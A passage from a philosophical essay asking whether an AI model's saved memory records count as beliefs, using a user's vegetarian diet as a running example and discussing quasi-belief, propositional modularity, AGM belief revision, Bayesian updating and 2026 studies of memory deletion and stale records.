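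The example of the creator seems to show that the rule is false as it stands. Without the rule, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would need another way to deny beliefs to fictional characters and companies, because their theories would otherwise attribute beliefs to too many things. This does not prove that language agents lack beliefs, but it is a reason to trust those theories less in unfamiliar cases. They note that anyone who accepts the leading theories of mental states has the same problem.

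### Quasi-belief

We can say much about a memory system without settling any of this. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we understand the language models we interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists would apply the same test to belief itself. Chalmers applies it only to the weaker notion and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

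If Ana's assistant consistently acts as if she is vegetarian, then it quasi-believes that she is. Fodor, Stalnaker and Schwitzgebel could all have agreed on that and still disagreed about the rest. The assistant with the reversed memory has the same quasi-belief, whatever is written in its file. So does one with a Blockhead inside it, and a marionette could have quasi-beliefs too. But Bradley's complaint about John Lin still applies. If a character's behaviour doesn't fit the belief that he is married, he lacks even the quasi-belief. Using the weaker term avoids the disputes about what is inside the system, but leaves the question of whether its behaviour fits the belief. It also leaves open what has the quasi-belief, which Chalmers takes to be an entity tied to a thread of conversation.

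Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the notion covers too much. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, turned its users' statements into questions, so it could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind. He also thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one.

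The comparison with ELIZA is a weaker objection than it looks. If we say that ELIZA wanted to know more about its users, we can predict little more than that it would ask another question, since it made little use of the answers. We can predict much more from saying that an assistant quasi-believes Ana is vegetarian, including what it will do about restaurants, recipes, shopping lists and soup. Chalmers's term can apply to both systems and still be much more useful for the assistant, though this doesn't answer Congdon if he is right that the difference is one of kind.

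He is right that the term "quasi-belief" postpones the main question, but whether that matters depends on what one wants to know. Quasi-beliefs are enough to explain why the assistant suggested a curry, or to predict whether deleting a record would change its next suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want to know whether an agent's life can go well or badly, and for that question it matters whether the agent really wanted its Valentine's Day party and really believed the guests were coming.

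## Whether each record works as a separate belief

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe an assumption of everyday psychology that they call propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. Their example is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator but has forgotten nothing else. Each belief is also assumed to have a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator, and to play a causal role in producing other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour.

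The assumption is weaker than it may sound. Henry couldn't believe that his car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. When somebody tells him where the keys are, he may also conclude that they aren't in his jacket, or that may never occur to him. He can even have long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom.

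The requirement about causes is stricter, because a person must be able to have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office, and she also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks is there. Either reason would take her to the office. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense allows that she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, even though the wish to send e-mail might have been enough without it. Beliefs can work in the same way. Inspector Clouseau can infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the village hotel is closed for the season, or from his belief that the morning train no longer runs. Common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which belief he used.

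### Networks without separate memories

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, for which such a question seems to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 sentences, including "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training.

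No particular part of Network A stores "Dogs have fur". Each judgement depends on many connection strengths, and each connection contributes to many judgements. The researchers trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference could be identified as the fact about eggs. If the memories were lists, the second would be the first with one more entry.

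Ramsey and colleagues argue that if networks of this kind correctly describe the psychology of human memory, and not merely the wiring underneath, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance once thought to explain burning. They take no position on whether the networks do describe it correctly. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can instead reject the networks as an account of that psychology.

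A language model's weights appear to be like Network A in this respect, since training adjusts many of them at once and nobody can simply look up the one that stores the fact about chickpeas. Ana's diet, however, is recorded in a text file, where it can be looked up directly. Ramsey and colleagues admit that a hidden system of separate codes would seriously undermine their argument, and researchers who train probes on a model's activations are partly looking for one.

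### What a list of saved memories adds

Some older psychological models treated memories as sentence-like strings that move one by one from a long-term store into a central processor's limited memory. Ramsey and colleagues consider these models compatible with propositional modularity. A searchable list of saved memories has nearly the same structure.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that a pattern of activation can't be a standing belief, because a network has at most one pattern at a time and people have many standing beliefs at once. Saved memories don't have this limit, since they last and a system can keep hundreds of them at once.

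Separate records in an assistant's memory aren't necessarily separate beliefs. There are three different claims here: the software stores a record separately, a user can remove it separately, and it has a separate effect on the reply. Software can remove an item separately without storing it in a separate location. As Ramsey and colleagues point out, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. It can still erase that sentence and leave the others intact.

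It is harder to establish that each record has a separate effect, but retrieval provides some of the evidence. If Ana asks about dinner and the search returns her diet but not her half-marathon, the diet record was available to the model and the running record had no effect on the answer. This is an advantage over Network A, where it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition played a part in a given answer.

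Once several records are in the context, though, the model processes them together with the question. Suppose the search returns both "Ana is vegetarian" and "Ana's flatmate allows no meat in their kitchen", and the assistant suggests chickpea curry. The assistant is now in Alice's position, with two records that each favour the same reply. Perhaps the model relied on only one of them, but nothing in the storage or retrieval shows which. Although the file stores the records separately, the model need not keep them separate in its computation.

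### The deletion test

One way to look for a separate effect is to delete a record, ask the same question again and compare the replies. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, give this test a precise form. Let M be the set of records in the context, and v(M) the average score, between 0 and 1, of the replies that the model gives with those records. The measured effect of a record m is then

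d(m) = v(M) − v(M without m)

In Ana's case, a reply could score 1 if the dinner contains no meat and 0 if it does. With both records in the context, the average is 1. It stays at 1 when only the diet record is removed, because the flatmate's rule also leads to a meatless dinner, and when only the flatmate's rule is removed, because of her diet. So d is zero for each record. Suppose that with neither record the assistant still happens to suggest a meatless dinner three times in ten. Removing both records then lowers the average from 1 to 0.3, a difference of 0.7, even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

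Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for harmful records, where either of two errors is enough to spoil an answer. They also tested it on 745 cases made from ten long conversations, planting false records among the five that the model received. In one case the correct answer was that John was in Italy in December 2023, and two differently worded false records put him there in January. Either error alone cut the score by half, and both together lowered it no further, so removing just one brought no improvement.

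Across the experiment, a method that judged each record by deleting it alone restored the right answer in 87.2% of cases with one false record, but in 6.3% of cases with two interchangeable false records. The researchers planted the errors, so these figures show how much redundancy weakens the test, not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

In a real assistant, deleting a record may cause the search to fetch another in its place. If the software always retrieves 25 entries, removing the record of Ana's diet could let in a note that her brother loves lamb, and the next dinner plan would reflect both changes. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing records from the set already retrieved, without searching again.

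The paper's own method uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a record changes the score when added to different combinations of the others. It gives Ana's two records 0.35 each, half of their joint effect, and so detects influence that deleting one record at a time misses. In the cases with interchangeable errors, it raised the recovery rate from 6.3% to 68.4%.

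The Shapley value doesn't show which of Alice's two reasons took her to the office. It would divide the credit equally between them even if one had played no part that morning, because it measures what each would contribute with and without the other. The deletion test can also miss the actual cause. If the e-mail alone would have taken Alice to the office, removing her wish to see her assistant would have changed nothing, even if that wish was why she went. Propositional modularity is therefore compatible with a deletion that has no effect. To find out which record produced a particular curry, one would have to trace the computation inside the model, and that might show that no single record did.

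Varying the question can make two records easier to tell apart. If Ana asks for a restaurant, her diet matters but the rule about her kitchen doesn't. If she asks what she can cook at home for a friend who eats meat, the rule matters more. Deleting one record at a time would probably change the answers to these questions in different ways. That would be good evidence that the records have separate roles over time, even if their effects on tonight's dinner can't be told apart.

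### Ana's diet in three places

A real account is likely to contain the same fact more than once. Suppose the software can draw on a saved memory that reads "Ana is vegetarian", a profile with the sentence "Ana is a vegetarian who likes Indian cooking and is training for a half-marathon", and an old chat in which Ana mentioned her diet while asking about a recipe.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory doesn't remove the mention from the chat. The table applies these rules to Ana's account. The last column gives the expected result if the software retrieves whatever is left.

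| What Ana does | Where her diet still appears | Likely dinner plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the old chat | Saved memory, profile | No meat |
| Deletes the saved memory | Profile, old chat | No meat |
| Removes her diet from the profile | Saved memory, old chat | No meat |
| Deletes the saved memory and the old chat | Profile | No meat, at least until the software rewrites the profile |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | All three | Uncertain |
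| Removes her diet from all three | Nowhere explicitly | Meat is possible, unless other records imply her diet |

Deleting any one of the three records doesn't change the dinner, so by the deletion test no record has an effect, yet deleting all three probably would change it. The second row would have been different in the original 2024 design, where ChatGPT relied only on the saved list. Deleting the one item would have removed her diet from everything the model could receive in a new conversation. OpenAI made ChatGPT's memory richer by letting it draw on past chats, but this also made deleting a single record less likely to remove a fact.

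The uncertain row concerns suppression. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place. The assistant might stop opening its replies with a remark about Ana's diet but still leave the chorizo out of a dinner plan, just as someone who promises not to bring up a friend's divorce still believes the friend is divorced. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the option works this way or keeps the diet out of the model's context altogether.

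To remove a fact completely, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then clear it from everywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files in their library and connected apps. If Ana turns memory off without deleting the chat and then turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from what she said there. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. A log kept only for those purposes is like the slip of paper in the drawer, since the system doesn't use it to answer her.

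The sources displayed under a reply only partly show what shaped it. If the saved memory appears in the list, Ana may reasonably conclude that it contributed, but not that the dinner would have been different without it. If the old chat doesn't appear, it may still have contributed, since the list can be incomplete. The memory summary may also omit details drawn from sources that OpenAI doesn't display individually.

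An unchanged dinner suggestion could also be a coincidence, since plenty of people who eat meat get suggestions for chickpea curry. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that look facts up in an outside database, comparing their answers in three conditions: with the fact present, with it deleted but retrieval still on, and with it deleted and retrieval off. A correct answer in the second condition may come from a related entry, while one in the third must come from the model alone. Ana could approximate the third condition by opening a temporary chat without personalisation and asking for several dinners. If half of them contain meat, and none do in her ordinary chats, then something in her records is affecting the suggestions.

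### Facts that no record states

Even a complete search for the word "vegetarian" might miss part of what the system can use. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations. One or more messages stated each secret outright, and about eight others supported it without stating it. In one example, the secret is that a company hires a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. A reader can work this out without being told, from a contract, a filing that names the firm's owner, records of a dinner and a staff list.

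Zhang and colleagues deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything the software had derived from them, and then asked a multiple-choice question that the model could decline to answer. In a system that stored every message word for word, the share of correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. This drop overstates the forgetting, because when the same models received the surviving evidence directly, rather than through the system's search, they recovered 85–99% of the secrets across five memory designs. In a check of the materials with one of these models, no single piece of evidence revealed a secret.

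A complete deletion must include every message that states the secret and at least one message from every group that together implies it. The average secret had 15.7 such groups, counting only those in which every message was needed, although deleting about three well-chosen supporting messages was enough to break them all. With ordinary software, in which a language model picked ten further messages to delete from twenty that the search had found, 39–76% of the secrets remained recoverable, mainly because much of the evidence wasn't among the twenty.

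Ana's account could be in a similar condition after she has cleared all three places. In one chat she replaces chicken with paneer, in another she asks for sweets without gelatine, and in a third she orders a special meal for a flight. Each request has other explanations, but together they suggest that she is vegetarian. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) also reports a case in which deleting the messages that explicitly mentioned something left indirect references to it. Zhang and colleagues designed their secrets to have indirect clues like these, so their percentages don't show how often real accounts contain such clues. They do show that a system can be ready to act on a fact that no record states, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its beliefs are its records.

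### A list and a rewritten profile

The difference between a list and a profile matters most when a user wants to remove something. Ana can delete the item "Ana is vegetarian" without changing the rest of the list. If she deletes the profile sentence about her diet, she also removes the mention of her taste for Indian cooking and her half-marathon. She can edit the sentence instead, but only if a separate phrase states her diet. The profile might only imply it, as in "Ana usually cooks dal or paneer and asks for substitutes when a recipe contains chicken".

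Some users noticed the change from a list of memories to a summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread started by a user called Deltarune on OpenAI's forum, one contributor recalls being able to find a wrong or stale item and fix or delete it, and complains that the summary merges many separate control points into one interpretation. Another worries that a detailed set of business records might shrink to the statement that the user works in jewellery. A reply signed Mark G. says that OpenAI doesn't intend the summary to replace saved memories. These few complaints aren't enough to tell how often the summaries lose detail, but they describe losing the individual entries that made the list resemble a set of separate beliefs.

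The rewritten profile resembles Network B in that one new fact may change the wording of several sentences, and comparing the old and new profiles may not show the fact as one separate addition. The likeness is limited because every version of the profile is in English. A reader can often tell that two differently worded profiles both describe a vegetarian, whereas Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing in common between the connections of Networks A and B that amounted to storing "Dogs have fur". The profile's contents can still be true or false, but they are less separate from one another.

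Forgetting can be hard even when memories are stored as a list. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, facts survived deletion both in systems that kept every message word for word and in systems that rewrote them. After the more thorough clean-up, 39–43% of the secrets were still recoverable from the system that rewrote the most, about the same as the 41–46% for separately stored messages. But the researchers removed every summary that drew on a deleted message, including any unrelated material in it. A product that did this to Ana's profile would delete what it had stored about her running as well as her diet.

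A system that stores facts separately may still fail to remove them when asked. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) compared several memory systems using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, has a more list-like memory than a model given the full conversation. Both did poorly on forgetting efficacy, but Mem0 did worse, scoring 8.5% compared with 26.8% for the model given the full conversation.

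### Whether human beliefs are more separable

Perhaps this asks too much of the assistant. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) doubts that people can lose beliefs strictly one at a time. In her version of the example, when Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can currently reach him by phone. Everyday psychology counts these as different beliefs. A friend of Ana's may also remember her diet from several meals, and forgetting one meal would leave the belief in place, just as deleting an old chat does.

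Ramsey and colleagues can partly reply that they never claimed each belief is independent of all others. They require only that, given a suitable background, one belief can be active while another that would have supported the same conclusion is not. Egan grants that everyday psychology is committed to something like this, but she denies that a network without separate parts must therefore lack separate beliefs.

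Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In molecular genetics, the gene has a distinct role in causing the disease. The chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the gene causes nothing. Similarly, a belief could be a separate cause at the level of psychology even if it is made up of many connections that also have other functions. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one representation can be added or deleted even though it is spread across the network.

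This reply also supports the claim that the assistant has separate beliefs, but not the claim that each record is one. If a belief can be a separate cause without a separate part underlying it, the assistant may have a single belief about Ana's diet that depends on a saved memory, a profile sentence and a chat. A test for that belief would remove everything that supports it and check whether the assistant treats her diet differently while still giving the same advice about her running. Deleting only the saved memory would not test the whole belief, because the profile sentence and the chat would remain.

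Records can also be more separate than beliefs ordinarily are. If a list contains both "Ana is vegetarian" and "Ana does not eat chicken", the user can delete either one and leave the other. A friend who still knew that Ana was vegetarian but no longer believed that she doesn't eat chicken would be hard to understand, because anyone who believes the first and knows what chicken is normally believes the second.

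## Whether records are revised as beliefs are

Suppose Ana's assistant can order food for her and has the record "Ana is vegetarian". On Friday she orders salmon through it. A friend who knew about her diet would weigh the order against what else he knew and how sure he had been that she was vegetarian. He might conclude that she had started eating fish, that she had never been a strict vegetarian, or that the salmon was for somebody else. The memory software may just replace the record with "Ana eats fish", without weighing the evidence.

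Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. Someone who believes that Saturday will be dry ought to become less sure as the forecast worsens. A record that changed at random, or never changed, would lack this responsiveness even if it guided every dinner suggestion correctly. Judging how records change therefore requires an account of how beliefs ought to change.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

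The best-known account comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. In the version that *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* reviews, an agent's beliefs form a set K of sentences, and a revision operation takes K and a new sentence p and returns a new set. AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from p and K together. It removes nothing.
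- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from what is left.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and keeps the result consistent, which may mean giving up some old beliefs.

Revision can be built from the other two. The agent first removes whatever rules out p and then adds p:

K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

If Ana mentions a sister for the first time, her assistant's memory needs only expansion, but if she says she has sold a car recorded there, it needs revision. Some memory software has similar commands. According to *Supersede* (2026), Mem0 prompts a language model to add, update or delete entries. But a command called "update" could do almost anything to the rest of the memory, whereas AGM's postulates restrict what a rational revision may do. The table compares the six basic postulates with software that simply overwrites an entry.

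| Postulate | What it requires of K \* p | Software that overwrites an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | It includes everything that follows from it | Fails, since the file holds only what someone or something wrote |
| Success | It includes p | Succeeds if the software extracts and saves p |
| Inclusion | It adds nothing beyond what K and p together imply | Fails if the model adds a guess of its own |
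| Vacuity | If p is consistent with K, all of K stays | Fails if a rewrite drops unrelated details |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction, unless p is itself one | Fails if the old fact survives in another record |
| Extensionality | Equivalent wordings of p give the same result | Fails if the software catches one wording and misses another |

The last failure occurred in an experiment by Sun and colleagues, where extraction picked up the Pomodoro technique when it was named but missed it when it was described. Two further postulates cover revision by two pieces of information at once. They require, roughly, that the agent give up no more of its beliefs than it must to accept both.

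*Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* points out that many possible revisions satisfy these conditions and that AGM does not single one out. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana is vegetarian, that vegetarians don't eat fish, and that Ana eats whatever she orders. Together these beliefs imply that she won't order salmon. If she does, the assistant must give up at least one of the three, but AGM doesn't determine which. Her friend might give up the third and suppose that she has a guest, while software that overwrites the diet record always gives up the first.

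AGM also assumes that the new information is correct. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) says AGM covers the case where the new information is correct beyond doubt and the old beliefs may be wrong or out of date. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* concedes that this policy isn't right in every situation and that the agent must have some good reason to prefer the new information. The assistant placed Ana's order, so it has an excellent reason to accept that she ordered salmon, but a much weaker reason to accept that she eats fish, which it inferred from the order. Software that writes this inference straight into the record treats it as if it had been observed.

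### Stored sentences and the reasons for them

AGM's belief sets are infinite. If K contains "Ana is vegetarian", it also contains "Ana is vegetarian or it is raining in Porto", and so on without end. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of theories of belief change, counts this among the main criticisms of the theory, since no real agent could represent such a set. People don't satisfy closure either, so the failure in the first row of the table doesn't count against stored records in particular.

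Saved memories resemble a belief base, a finite list of sentences from which other beliefs follow. Logicians use belief bases when they want something a computer can store. The wording of a base can affect how it is revised, even when its consequences stay the same. For example, a list might store "Ana is vegetarian" and "Ana is training for a half-marathon" separately, while a profile says both in one sentence. AGM treats the list and the profile as the same belief set because they have the same consequences, so the same revision must give the same result for both. Treated as belief bases, they can give different results. Deleting the sentence about Ana's diet therefore removes her half-marathon from the profile but not from the list.

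A base can also leave out why the agent holds the beliefs in it. Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) contrasts two accounts of rational belief change. On the foundations theory, a person keeps track of her reasons and gives up a belief when she no longer has a good reason for it. On the coherence theory, she may keep a belief after forgetting how she came by it, as long as she has no reason to reject it. Harman favoured the coherence theory because people forget most of their reasons, and storing them all would clutter the mind. But he held that a person should give up a belief once she believes that her reasons for it were no good.

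Suppose the assistant concluded from six requests for recipes that Ana is vegetarian, and she later mentions that those dinners were for her flatmate. The system could withdraw the conclusion at once if it had stored the requests as the reason, but a record that says only "Ana is vegetarian" has no link to them. On Harman's account, people also hold beliefs without keeping track of the reasons. The woman from Porto, for example, presumably can't recall how she learned where she was born. But losing track of the reasons is a problem when they turn out to be bad. Once Ana explains, a friend may well remember that the recipes were what convinced him. The assistant can do the same only if its software retrieves both the record and the old chats, and the model then connects them.

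Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system was an early program of the first kind. It recorded a justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed. Ding and colleagues found that memory systems seldom store where a record came from, which means few assistants keep anything comparable to Doyle's justifications.

### What one salmon order should change

AGM deals in beliefs that an agent either has or lacks, but the friend's problem on Friday is partly one of degree. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, can show how far one order should move him. Let V be the claim that Ana is vegetarian and S the salmon order. Say that the friend begins 95% sure of V. Vegetarians do occasionally order salmon, perhaps for a guest, so he gives S a probability of 0.05 if V is true. If V is false, he gives it 0.5. Then

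P(V given S) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.0475 / 0.0725 ≈ 0.66

He should be much less sure that she is vegetarian, but still think it more likely than not. If she orders salmon again a week later, the same calculation starts from 0.66 and gives about 0.16. A third order lowers the probability to about 0.02.

The friend starts at odds of 19 to 1 in favour of V. Each order is ten times as likely if V is false, so it divides the odds by ten, first to 1.9 to 1 and then to 0.19 to 1. This holds only if the orders are independent, given the truth about her diet. If both dinners were for the same visiting brother, the second order adds little evidence, and the friend's probability for V should stay near 0.66.

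Overwriting replaces "Ana is vegetarian" with "Ana eats fish" the first time she orders fish, whether the old record rested on one remark from 2024 or Ana had talked about her diet every week for two years. The friend's confidence that she is vegetarian would differ greatly between those cases. If he began 99.9% sure, one order would leave him 99% sure.

A record doesn't have to hold a number. People rarely calculate, and many of their beliefs seem to be all or nothing. Ordinary language can also express doubt well enough. A note that says "Ana has said she is vegetarian, but she ordered salmon on Friday; ask before assuming" would serve the assistant better than either of the flat sentences, and any current language model could write it. A record is revised as a belief is if changes to it depend on how strong the new evidence is and how much evidence there was before. Software that always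 keeps the latest entry ignores both.

### Which other records should change

Suppose Ana then tells the assistant that she went back to eating meat last month. The diet record is now out of date, and so are some of the records the system based on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, designed memory software to find them. It stores records as points in a graph and draws a link wherever one record supports another or is used in a decision. When new evidence replaces a record, the software follows the links from that record and gives each record it reaches one of four states. The table applies this scheme to Ana.

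| Record | Connection with her old diet | New state |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana is vegetarian" | The new statement replaces it | Superseded |
| "Ana will want the meatless menu at the office dinner" | Her diet supported it | Needs verification |
| "Ordered the meatless menu for Ana on 3 June" | The decision used the record above | Historical only |
| "Ana's flatmate allows no meat in their kitchen" | Similar subject, but no dependence | Active |
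| "Ana is training for a half-marathon" | None | Active |

The flatmate's rule shows why the links matter. Software that discarded every record similar in meaning to the diet record would discard this rule too, and the assistant might then suggest roast lamb, which nobody may cook in that kitchen. The second row needs care for a different reason. Ana may still prefer the meatless menu, so that record may still be true even though it has lost its support.

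Wang and colleagues keep the text of every record, including superseded ones. If Ana asks what she used to eat, the old record gives the right answer. Keeping it also helps if the update proves to be a mistake. Under recovery, a much-disputed AGM postulate, an agent who gives up a belief and then takes it back should regain whatever she lost along with it. If a memory deletes the diet record and everything built on it, adding the diet record back won't restore the rest. Recovery would be possible if the memory only changed the records' states.

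They tested the software on 300 questions in 100 invented cases, and it gave more correct final answers than the five other designs they tried. When they stopped it from spreading changes along links, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference too small to rule out chance. Each case had six old records and a single chain of dependence, two links long. The researchers supplied the links by hand, so the software never had to work out from ordinary text which records depended on which. That is the harder part of the task, and people do a fair amount of it without effort. In the wider literature, Ding and colleagues find research on revising a record but not on updating other records to match.

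### A record that becomes false by itself

So far Ana has always done or said something new, but a record can also become false while nobody says anything. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." A record that the user is in Singapore is true that evening but false a week later, when the user is at home.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks for take-out that is still open tonight. The reply based on the stale record gives the time as 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends restaurants that never close. The reply based on the newer memory recommends places near the user's home in Portola Valley, California, where it is still Saturday. OpenAI captioned the first reply "The model thinks the user is still in Singapore."

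The caption is a natural way to describe the mistake, and it attributes a belief to the model. But the software kept the sentence from one week to the next, and the model only answered as though the sentence were current. One could say that the whole system had a belief it failed to revise, or equally that it had a correct note about one evening and misread it as a note about today. If the record had read "On 4 July the user was in Singapore", it would have stayed true, and only the conclusion about dinner would have been wrong.

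Logicians call this kind of change update, in which the agent brings old beliefs into line with a world that has changed. They distinguish it from revision, in which the agent learns more about a world that has stayed the same. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed separate postulates for update. The difference affects what the agent should conclude about the past. Suppose a record from last year says Ana is vegetarian, and the agent now learns that she eats meat. The record was right when it was written if she started eating meat last month, but wrong from the start if she was never vegetarian.

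A person makes many updates like the Singapore one without evidence about the particular case, relying on background knowledge such as that business trips last about a week and that her colleague has a house in California. OpenAI's background process does something similar when it rewrites the record of a planned trip in the past tense once July is over. The new sentence is true only if the trip took place. If the conference moved online in June and the user never mentioned it, the process has replaced an accurate record of the plan with a false claim that the user went. A careful friend might be less certain, and ask how Singapore was in a tone that allowed for the trip having fallen through.

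Another approach lets confidence fade with time. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes *Nous*, an experimental memory system that gradually moves each stored probability towards complete uncertainty unless new evidence supports it. With two possible values and a retention factor of 0.99 a day, a claim stored at 0.95 would fall to about 0.83 after 30 days. The factor has to vary by subject, since a belief about a birthplace shouldn't fade at all and a belief about tonight's hotel should be gone in days. Once the hotel belief has faded, the system doesn't know where the user is, while a person would conclude that she is probably at home. Singh's tests never triggered the fading, so they don't show how well it works.

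In OpenAI's own tests of its method, the score for freshness rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the 2026 system, and the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI says the freshness test uses prompts whose correct answer depends significantly on the passage of time. *Supersede* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released neither a benchmark nor a method that outsiders could use to check such systems. If the figures are right, ChatGPT still got about a quarter of the time-dependent prompts wrong. A person who was wrong that often about whether her friends were back from holiday would seem inattentive, but we would still say she had beliefs about them.

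### Tests with outdated and conflicting information

Independent researchers have tested language models on changes that users imply but don't state. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that he broke his leg playing basketball. He doesn't mention the bicycle, but an assistant that still plans his commute by bike has missed that he probably can't ride. In another, a user who lived in Seattle talks about setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Portland.

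The researchers asked each model three questions about every scenario. In the first, they asked whether the old fact still held. In the second, they treated the old fact as still true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. In the third, they asked for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning either remark. The best model answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. Models often accepted a false assumption in the question, and they had trouble recognizing that a change in one part of a person's life affected another.

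At least some of these failures come from how the models use information, rather than from poor search. The researchers gave the language models without memory software the whole conversation history where it fitted, so these models usually had both remarks in context, but they still often failed to act on the newer one. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were recent in the spring of 2026, but stronger ones have appeared since, so today's systems may score higher than 55.2%.

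Some scenarios also require more certainty than the evidence supports. A user says he has grown used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in his boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark takes this to mean that he no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on holiday in Arizona. By Bayes' rule, the scorpion makes it less likely that he lives in Portland, and how much less depends on how often people from Portland travel. Asking him would be better than rewriting his address. A test that has to mark each answer right or wrong can't easily give credit for holding a belief less firmly.

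*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether a model can distinguish changes in a user's beliefs that were caused by evidence from changes that weren't. It contains 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions, about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions the user changes her view after seeing new evidence, in some she contradicts herself, and in others nothing relevant happens. Human annotators scored her stance on several questions after each session, from −1 to +1, and the model had to estimate the same scores.

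Myakala and colleagues measure revision by comparing the model's error with the size of the real change. If a user's view of a treatment moves from −0.4 to 0.2 and the model estimates 0.1, it is off by 0.1 on a change of 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.83. GPT-4o averaged about 0.83 when it could search earlier sessions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.74. On a second measure, intended to show whether a model stays steady without new evidence, Claude scored 0.81 and GPT-4o scored 0.61. Access to earlier sessions raised the revision score by an average of 0.09 across seven models and hardly changed steadiness. They conclude that models which follow real changes well are also easily moved without good reason.

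That conclusion is less secure than it looks because the formula for steadiness, as printed, multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual stance. When her stance hasn't changed, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate has changed, so the formula can't detect the unwarranted changes it is meant to measure. Either the researchers calculated something else or the reported differences come from small changes in the annotators' scores. A third measure avoids this problem by taking how often a model changes its estimate when there is evidence and subtracting how often it does so when there is none. Claude scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, which suggests that both responded to evidence to some extent. All seven models date from 2024.

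The benchmark also concerns the user's beliefs, which a model can track without sharing. If Ana comes to think that a supplement cures colds, a good assistant should revise its record of what she thinks without changing its own view of the supplement.

### Memory with degrees of belief

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a memory that stores degrees of confidence directly. Their paper, *Belief Memory*, begins with an agent that calls an online service several times and gets no answer. The service may be down for good, or it may only be limiting requests for an hour. Ordinary memory software keeps one conclusion, "the service failed", so in later sessions the agent avoids the service and never makes the call that would show the conclusion to be wrong. Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error. People make the same error when they avoid a restaurant for ten years after one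 bad meal.

Their software, BeliefMem, keeps several candidate conclusions for each subject and gives each a score between 0 and 1. If p is the current score and s the strength of new supporting evidence, as estimated by a language model, the new score is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

up to a limit of 0.99. A conclusion at 0.7 that gains evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 0.85. The search then returns all the candidates with their scores, so the agent can see that the service may only have been busy and try it again.

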